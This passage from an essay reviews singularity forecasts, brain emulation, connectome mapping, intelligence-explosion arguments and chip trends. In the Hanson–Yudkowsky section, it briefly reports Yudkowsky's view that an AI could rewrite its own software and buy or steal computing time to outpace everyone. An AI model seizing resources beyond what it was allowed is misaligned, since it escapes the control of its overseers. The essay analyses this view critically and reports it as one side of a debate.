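Allen and Greaves's main argument was that smarter software required a deep understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to develop. They also expected the work to get harder because of a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example, that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation between neurons they find. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, Allen and Greaves also described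 discoveries as irregular, with "unpredictable flashes of insight" between long periods of slow laboratory work. Armstrong made much the same distinction at the Summit a year later.

Kurzweil answered with the genome argument, writing that if every neural circuit were unique, the design of the brain would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, more than the genome can hold. His figure is about right, given the 460 trillion bytes calculated above. But circuits can share a design and still end up different. Myers had already pointed out that cortical neurons of the same type look alike, yet each is "as unique as a snowflake", with differences that the genome doesn't specify.

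The genome argument suggests that the complexity brake can't last forever, since a design of limited size leaves a limited amount to discover. But researchers could still be very far from that limit.

Allen and Greaves also doubted that anyone could copy a brain without understanding it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird: knowing its complete anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed this. He wanted to learn how the types of neurons work and how the modules connect, and then use those methods in AI, so the two sides were closer on this point than they sounded. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and had apparently not read his 2005 book.

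The remaining option was to build an equivalent of the brain from scratch. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* points out that Allen and Greaves's argument works only if understanding the brain, duplicating it and building an equivalent are all unlikely by 2045. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from success and not speeding up much. AI Impacts found such claims too vague to evaluate, because slow progress towards a distant goal doesn't rule out a particular date unless someone measures both the speed and the distance. Kurzweil's forecast was vague in the same way.

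Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would move slowly, but wrong about how much AI depended on it. They wrote that without a deep understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Engineers have since built very capable AI by training neural networks, though they still lack that understanding.

### How much detail to copy

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain in enough detail that nobody would need to understand what it was doing. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard plan for it, distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from a few large modules down to single molecules and quantum effects. A programmer working with large modules needs to know what each one does. At the finer levels, the programmer only needs to know how small parts behave, but the scan and the computer have to handle far more of them.

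Most participants in the workshop behind the plan expected the right level to be somewhere in the middle. AI Impacts reproduces the figures for the three middle levels. One set of dates assumes a budget of $1 million and follows the trend in ordinary computers, and the other follows the trend in supercomputers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
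|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Even the lowest figure is 10,000 times Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and 50 times Kurzweil's. The dates imply that ordinary computers double in power about every two years and supercomputers about every year. A budget of $1,000 instead of $1 million requires another ten doublings of ordinary computers, which delays the simplest emulation until the early 2060s, whereas Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 computer matching the brain was 2023.

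The choice of level matters just as much. Going from the first row to the third takes 23 doublings, which adds 45 years for ordinary computers and 25 for supercomputers. The choice depends on a question in biology that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists among the field's main unsolved problems.

Zanichelli and colleagues also keep Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce them by the same internal process. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

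### Modha, Markram and the Human Brain Project

Around 2009, two researchers gave dates for when a computer might simulate a human brain. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's work on brain-like computing, predicted a human-scale simulation running in real time by 2018. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne whose team had modeled a tiny piece of rat cortex, said building a human brain in a computer was possible within ten years.

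Modha's model treated each neuron as a single point that added up its inputs and fired, while Markram's gave neurons branches with electrical currents flowing through them. In November 2009, when IBM announced a simulation with about as many neurons as a cat's cortex, Markram wrote to the company and called the claim a hoax. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, Markram's level of detail takes 10,000 times as much computing power as Modha's.

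IBM reached human scale well before 2018, at least in the number of neurons. In 2012 Modha's team simulated 530 billion very simple neurons with 137 trillion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*. But the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. IBM did not close that gap by 2018, which would have required speed to double more than ten times in six years, or about once every seven months.

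In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for ten years of funding, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its goals and management, and in 2015 Markram lost his leading role. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases and a shared online research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulation of a whole human brain at the level of detail Markram had promised.

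EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* reports on a simulation of one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion connections. The real hemisphere has roughly 3,000 times as many neurons, which gives an idea of how far such simulations are from a full copy of the brain.

Modha's target was measurable, since he could count neurons and time the simulation. Markram's ten years also had to include discovering how human neurons connect and behave, and he had no rate of progress from which to estimate how long that would take.

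### What researchers have mapped

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Animal and year | Neurons in the map | Share of the brain |
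|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, 1986 | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Female fruit fly, 2024 | About 139,000 | Whole brain |
| Human, 2024 | About 16,000 | 0.00007% |
| Mouse, 2025 | About 120,000 | 0.2% |
| Male fruit fly, 2025 | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |

The 2024 fly map was the first of a complete adult fly brain (Rivera 2024, *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*). The male fly map also covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (Janelia Research Campus, *Male CNS Connectome*). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the neuron count. Both mammal samples are about a cubic millimeter of cortex, and people have fully checked only 104 of the neurons in the human sample.

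There will almost certainly be no complete map of the human brain by the date Kurzweil predicted. The human sample would have to double 20 times by the end of 2030, or about once every ten weeks. He also underestimated the resolution required. Researchers now need about 40 nanometers or better to see individual synapses, which produces at least 125 times as much image data as a resolution of 200 nanometers. Images of a whole human brain at 10 nanometers would fill more than 2 × 10²¹ bytes.

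A forecaster could now draw a curve for the cost of mapping neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, adjusted for inflation, it fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, halving roughly every five years. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, though human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. If the cost kept halving at the same rate, it would reach $1 billion in the 2090s.

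Two data points are very weak evidence of a trend, and progress could easily speed up. New AI tools have cut the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, so people have much less to correct. Still, over the past forty years the cost of mapping neurons has fallen far more slowly than the cost of computing.

### From maps to working models

A wiring map leaves out much of what a modeler needs, such as the strength of each connection and the chemicals that each neuron responds to. Researchers have to work these out partly by recording living brains, which is harder than mapping dead ones. The most complete recordings made at one time cover about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons. The largest recording in mice covers about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain. The most common method also takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, which is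 too slow to catch most individual impulses.

Allen and Greaves's comparison with bird anatomy therefore holds up well. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, but their best models reproduce only some of its behaviors. Models based on the fly's connectome cover its entire brain and have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. This is real progress in 17 years, but Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten aspects of realism, and none scored well on all of them.

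Simulations of larger brains have many neurons but are based on much less biological data. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported simulating a network of 86 billion simple neurons, as many as in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Nobody has a human wiring map, so the team based the connections on brain scans that show large bundles of fibers but not individual synapses.

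The most detailed simulation of a mouse cortex runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and has about 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections (Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*). Much of the data came from Allen's institute. Fugaku takes about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

In Germany, researchers have shown that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex. They had not yet run the full simulation when Futurism's *Computer Brain* covered the work. JUPITER performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is what Sandberg and Bostrom thought this type of model would need. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, expects to learn something from size alone, because large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones".

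For a brain of 86 billion neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues see processing speed as less of a problem than memory and the links between processors. They estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. That many such neurons would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. A top graphics processor in 2025 had 288 gigabytes, so holding the model would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. Forecasters who counted only operations per second left out memory and the links between processors, which may be more expensive.

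Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting related fields. Progress may have been slow partly because so little effort has gone into it, so it is hard to say how quickly a larger field could have moved.

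## 2006 to 2013: the argued step from human level to superintelligence

Even a perfect copy of a brain would be only as intelligent as the person it came from, and a singularity required machines to go well beyond that level. Kurzweil based his argument for this step on computers' advantages in speed, memory and copying. His team, for example, spent years correcting one research computer as it learned to recognize speech from thousands of hours of recordings, and any other computer could then download the result.

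These advantages are real, but we can't work out from them how far the machines will surpass people, or how soon. To give a sense of the pace, Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. For them one year "would be like a millennium". Once they are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour brings a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so his arithmetic uses only the speed and leaves out the extra intelligence, which he had no way to convert into progress.

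### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil did calculate his date for the singularity, but he calculated it from hardware. AI Impacts reconstructs the steps from the main text of *The Singularity Is Near*:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new hardware performs 10²⁶ operations per second.
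- All human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, at 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.
- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. A trillion dollars then buys 10³⁵, a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

Kurzweil put the singularity at the last step, in 2045, when computing power would be a billion times humanity's. He thought that merely matching humanity's computing power, in the early 2030s, would not expand intelligence enough to count. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the singularity should require a factor of a billion. On the same figures, a factor of a million would move the date to around 2041.

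The dates also require computing power to double about every five months, since going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years takes 30 doublings. Even the formula in the book's appendix, which assumes accelerating growth, doesn't reach 10²⁶ until about 2049. If computing power doubled once a year from the early 2030s, it would reach 10²⁶ in the early 2060s.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats operations as intelligence. The 10³⁵ operations per second include every phone, game console and accounting system sold that year. Kurzweil had to assume that software would let all this hardware think as well as a brain does. He also assumed that a billion times as much thinking is a billion times as much intelligence, which doesn't follow, because a billion average chess players don't amount to one player who is a billion times as good.

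For the software, Kurzweil cited progress in neuroscience, writing that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. But AI Impacts points out that he never used these rates to estimate when the software would be ready, or compared them with the hardware schedule.

Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed the event he predicts for it. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will be able by then to connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent.

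### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

The usual argument for superintelligence is older than the hardware forecasts and doesn't depend on them. It comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He added the condition, which later writers often dropped, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

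Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far better than people at everything. He offered only a guess about how to get there from human level. The British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. If so, falling prices would close the gap within a year or two of the first affordable human-level machine. But he gave no reason for the factor of two, and he described the whole work as speculative. He expected to see an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

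People solve problems much faster than natural selection does because they can try out ideas in their heads. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that superhuman minds would run such simulations far faster still and would use them to create more intelligent minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". He also thought that our models of the world would stop working at that point, and wrote that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He based his thirty-year forecast largely on the trend in hardware, without showing a calculation.

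The comparison with natural selection gives some reason to expect a large change of pace, since the arrival of human intelligence caused one. We can't infer from it how large the next change would be or how long it would take.

Vinge was clearer than Kurzweil about the difference between speed and intelligence. He called a human-equivalent mind running on very fast hardware "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also have to think better, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would add up to any human insight. A hardware forecast can at best date the weak kind, and Vinge thought the strong kind was the better guide to life after the singularity.

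He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed, which would make the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times too weak. In that case, engineers would never automate the design of complicated chips, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. Few singularity writers offered such a useful test, although hardware could keep improving for many years without producing a superhuman mind.

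### Why the strong claims conflict

In September 2007, the month of the second Summit, Yudkowsky (2007) complained on the institute's blog that people were mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought and stated a moderate and a strong claim for each.

| School | Moderate claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise dates | Kurzweil |
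| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that happens after they arrive | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can find ways to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, up to the limits of physics | Good, Yudkowsky |

The moderate claims are compatible, but the strong ones contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. According to the event-horizon school, the forecaster can't do this because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. According to the intelligence-explosion school, the curve is wrong, because once machines do the research, progress will run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

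This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's later dates. He expected human-level machines in 2029 but used the same hardware projections for dates as late as 2059. If those machines can design chips, they should change the pace of hardware progress, and a curve fitted to the work of human engineers can't show by how much. Kurzweil could answer that his curve already includes feedback from better computers, but that feedback comes from tools that help human designers, whereas a human-level machine could replace them.

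He also rejected the strong form of the event horizon, writing in the 2001 essay that people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. He was probably right about some broad features, such as the limits that physics sets, but a date in the 2040s is a much more specific claim.

### Chalmers's premises

The most careful version of the argument came out of the Summits. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the 2009 event and developed the subject into a paper. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued as follows:

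1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is also conditional on there being no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine.

Chalmers chose such long periods because he distrusted the dates. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide because software was the biggest obstacle. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100.

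For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argued that engineers should produce intelligence faster than evolution did, because they have foresight and evolution had none. Some philosophers object that a computer could copy all of a person's behavior and still understand nothing. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behavior, because a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands.

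The argument from evolution faces a better objection. Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone who asks how easily it evolves must come from a planet where it did, so our existence doesn't show that evolving intelligence is easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) gave the argument from evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

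The second premise rests on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms usually qualify. Human reproduction doesn't, Chalmers argued, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation doesn't clearly qualify either, since a more accurate emulation is only a closer copy of the same person. This weakens the link between his best argument for the first premise and his argument for the second. He answered that fast emulated researchers would help find an extendible method, which is plausible, but how long they would need is also unknown.

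The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. If people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, and each machine builds another 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

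Chalmers identified the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He defended it by comparing Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability separated inventing the computer from designing nothing of importance. The comparison shows that small differences in ability can have large effects, but it doesn't test the thesis, because Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

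The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If scores go from 100 to 200 to 400, each generation gains 100 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines gain equal amounts, so the percentage gain keeps falling. Chalmers accepted that some scale would always make the argument fail, and he asked only for one that fits our intuitions. He also restated the argument, replacing intelligence with any ability, such as programming, that helps to create more of itself and correlates with other abilities people care about. This improved the argument because researchers can measure programming ability.

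### Objections to the explosion

After hearing Chalmers give a talk on the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no reasons for his premises. In the published paper, Chalmers defines all three terms and gives reasons for his premises, though his definitions still rely on an intuitive idea of how much more intelligent a human is than a mouse.

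The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published 26 commentaries. Chalmers counted about four as firmly expecting a singularity, eleven more as sympathetic, three as mildly skeptical, and seven as rejecting the idea.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the most relevant objection, arguing that intelligence will approach a limit if each increase is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that he had defined every step as at least a fixed size. The reply is correct, but McDermott can still ask why machines should always be able to take another step of that size. Chalmers acknowledged that this question was still open and was disappointed that none of the commentators had discussed the proportionality thesis itself.

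He also repeated a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, probably because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because brains have limits. AI design may be different, since engineers can change the machine itself. But the parody shows that Good's reasoning needs some evidence about how the gains change from one generation to the next.

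Robin Hanson instead doubted that one machine could race ahead of everyone. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published the debate as a book. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) summarizes a view he attributes to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed the summary. On this view, a single AI is small compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time most improvements to AI would come from the rest of the world. No machine could contribute more than a tiny fraction of them by improving itself.

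Hanson expected rapid growth, but he thought it would be spread over many machines and firms, giving people some chance to react. In his model of an economy that runs emulated brains, owners can turn computers directly into skilled workers, and world output takes between a month and a year to double.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI could escape this dependence because it could rewrite its own software and buy or steal time on existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. The two men therefore disagreed about how much an AI could gain from changes it made alone, compared with what it got from everybody else. In 2008 no AI could do much of its own research, so neither man had an example to check his view against.

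In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson also complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that average IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade, and culture was improving too, so ordinary progress would eventually reach any level. Chalmers answered that 300 years at that rate adds only 90 points, which might be enough for AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

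### The missing exponent

One version of the argument did produce a date. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short form that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because they think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument.

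The calculation fails if any part of the work can't speed up. If building and testing each new chip takes six months regardless of how fast the designers think, the doublings can never be less than six months apart. Speed would still grow a thousandfold every five years, but it would never become infinite.

A simple model shows what a calculation for intelligence would have needed. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI, starting at 1 for human level, and let p describe how much intelligence helps to produce more of it:

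**dI/dt = 0.1 × Iᵖ**

Intelligence starts out growing by 10 percent a year whatever the value of p. If p is 1, the growth rate stays at 10 percent, which is Chalmers's proportionality thesis in continuous form. If p is less than 1, each further gain is harder to get and the rate falls. If p is more than 1, the rate rises.

| p | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 19 years | Time to reach 100 |
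|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 180 years |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 46 years |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 400 | 18 years |

With p = 1.5, the solution becomes infinite in year 20. In reality some physical limit would stop the growth before then, but the machines would already be far more intelligent than people. With p = 0.5, machines take 180 years to become a hundred times as intelligent as people. The three cases are almost the same after five years, so even someone watching would have trouble telling them apart early on.

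Nobody had measured p, and the initial growth rate was also unknown. A hardware forecast could at best supply the starting date, because the time from there to superintelligence depends on both. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg found that even slightly increasing returns usually lead to radical growth in existing economic models. The forecast is therefore most sensitive when p is close to 1, where a small measurement error could change it completely. He also described a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur", in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes.

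### Attempts to do better

In October 2010, Sandberg and Shulman presented a paper in Munich, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010), about what happens if software takes longer than hardware. It restates the argument, which they found in Moravec, Solomonoff, Vinge and others, that cheap hardware will exceed the brain within several decades, the software will probably follow within two decades of that, and so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. In his blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) allowed thirty years for the software to follow. The ten-year difference between these summaries of the same argument suggests how little anyone knew about the software.

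Their own conclusion was that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. Suppose that hardware doubles in price-performance every two years and that the software arrives just when a $1,000 computer can run one human-level mind. If the software arrives twenty years later instead, a $1,000 computer can run a thousand such minds, or one mind at up to a thousand times the speed, so the change is more sudden.

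In 1993, Vinge expected the software for human-level AI to take many false starts and therefore to arrive on hardware well beyond the brain's. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute later listed reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI, including that software can run on any faster hardware already available and that people can copy it (Salamon 2011). In this combined argument, Moore's law helps to determine how abrupt the singularity will be, rather than when it will happen. This use of the trend seems sounder than Kurzweil's, because it needs no assumption about when the software will be ready.

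Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser developed the case in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), which Yudkowsky recommended as a compact survey. They listed developments that might delay AI, such as an end to Moore's law, and others that might speed it up, such as better algorithms and larger datasets, rather than extrapolating a trend to a particular year. They thought it would be a mistake to be 90 percent confident either that AI would come within the century or that it would not.

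Other writers argued about what might slow an intelligence explosion. Sandberg had listed seven candidates, including investment, the time experiments take, the complexity of software and delays in communication. He asked which mattered most and how anyone could find out. In 2011, IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* went through his list item by item and concluded that none was likely to matter much. This answered his first question, but the question of how to find out was harder and called for measurements.

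Yudkowsky came closest to asking for them in his 2013 paper. He called the unknown quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved abilities on itself. He compared it with k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and their number doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same average and no delay, it would have taken a tenth of a second. Fermi could control the reactor because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms well enough to calculate beforehand that it would start between the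 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood thinking nearly as well.

He described a possible future for each range of k:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, as in Hanson's view.
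- In an "explosion", k is far above 1, and the first AI that can keep improving itself leaves everyone behind.

Yudkowsky favored the explosion, and his evidence came from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the later improvements to the brain don't seem to have been much harder to find. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". It is interesting evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it can't give a value for k, because we have no scale for comparing the two gains in intelligence, and natural selection may find some changes easy that engineers find hard. The evidence for combustion is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, but nobody could redesign their own brain during that time.

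He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns so that others could test it against history. The paper presents this task as an open problem.

### Why nobody had a number

The most basic difficulty was that intelligence had no scale. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later philosophical critique, breaks a singularity hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that this leads to a break in human history. Kurzweil used computing power, which has a unit but is less relevant than intelligence, the quantity Good and Chalmers used without a unit. Chalmers suggested measuring programming ability, which offered a way around this problem. A researcher in 2010 could have tested programs on it, but they would have scored close to zero because no program could yet do much programming by itself.

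Data did exist for one related process, the use of computers to improve computers. By Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar rose about 250 trillion-fold over the twentieth century, while its growth rate rose only 3.4-fold. In the simple model above, that corresponds to a p of about 1.04. But human engineers with growing budgets produced this growth, so the figure is weak evidence about machines that redesign themselves. AI companies did not begin to measure how much AI speeds up AI research until the 2020s.

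Vinge's thesis may also have discouraged people from modeling how quickly superhuman minds would improve, since there is no point in trying if nobody can know anything about the world after such minds appear. This is a weak reason not to try, because the first steps beyond human level would start from machines that people had built and could study.

The Singularity Institute had the strongest interest in the question, but it was more concerned with giving an AI the right goals. For that work, whether an intelligence explosion was possible and how much warning people would get mattered much more than whether it came in 2030 or 2060. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky listed the explosion's date among the things people would like to know but probably can't.

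## 2005 to 2026: whether the computing power arrived on time

The hardware forecasts gave a speed, a price and a year, so we can check them. Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s, and Kurzweil expected it to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ by about 2023. Moravec was about right, but $1,000 still bought less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure at the end of 2025. Much of the shortfall comes from a change in chips around 2005, the year Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out.

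### Why processors stopped running faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. If the dimensions and the voltage both shrink by a factor of 1.4, then C and V each fall by that factor and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast, so its power use falls by half. Twice as many of these transistors fit into the same area, so a chip of the same size runs 1.4 times as fast and produces no more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

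The rapid growth in chip speed ended around 2005 because the voltage could not keep falling. At about one volt, too much current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. With the voltage stuck, running a chip faster made it hotter. Intel's desktop processors reached 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004, and the fastest ones twenty years later ran at about 6 billion. If the speed had kept doubling every two years, they would have reached almost 4,000 billion.

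Kurzweil's yearly doublings depended on this speedup, because he assumed chips would run twice as fast each time the number of transistors doubled. Dennard's rules give only a 1.4-fold speedup per doubling. Designers in the 1990s got more by splitting each instruction into shorter steps, but that had limits too. Once the speed stopped rising, growth had to come from the transistor count alone, which doubled every two years at best, about half the pace Kurzweil needed.

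Moore's law also slowed. Intel had introduced smaller transistors about every two years, but its 2014 generation came roughly half a year late, and the next one, planned for about 2016, reached large-scale production only in 2019. Other manufacturers, especially TSMC in Taiwan, were less delayed.

Kurzweil had expected three-dimensional carbon nanotube circuits to take over by about then, but processors still use silicon. Growth continued because engineers found a different way to use the transistors they had.

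### Graphics processors and shorter numbers

An ordinary processor is designed to finish one chain of instructions as quickly as possible. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Engineers developed it for drawing images, where every pixel needs similar treatment. It also suits neural networks, because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a GPU can calculate many entries of the result at the same time. For this kind of work, designers can increase speed by adding transistors, without raising the clock rate.

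Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, then specialized them further. In 2016 it added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 it added "tensor cores", units that multiply small matrices. In each clock cycle, a first-generation tensor core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, or 64 multiplications and 64 additions. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Later chips also handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed.

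Comparing chips at different levels of precision can exaggerate progress. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024. But the first figure is for 16-bit operations and the second is for 4-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of four. The second figure also applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which accounts for another factor of two. The remaining gain is still large, at about 130-fold. The other factor of eight will be hard to repeat, since a 4-bit number can lose only three more bits.

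The gains are also narrower than those of the 1990s, when a new processor made almost every program faster. Thousands of parallel units do little to speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip. Nvidia's top chip of 2025 has less 64-bit hardware than its predecessors because the company used the space for AI hardware.

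If anything, the specialization of AI chips favors Kurzweil's forecast. From 2000 onward he meant to count the simple calculations of a neural network, and AI chips are very good at those.

### How fast price-performance grew

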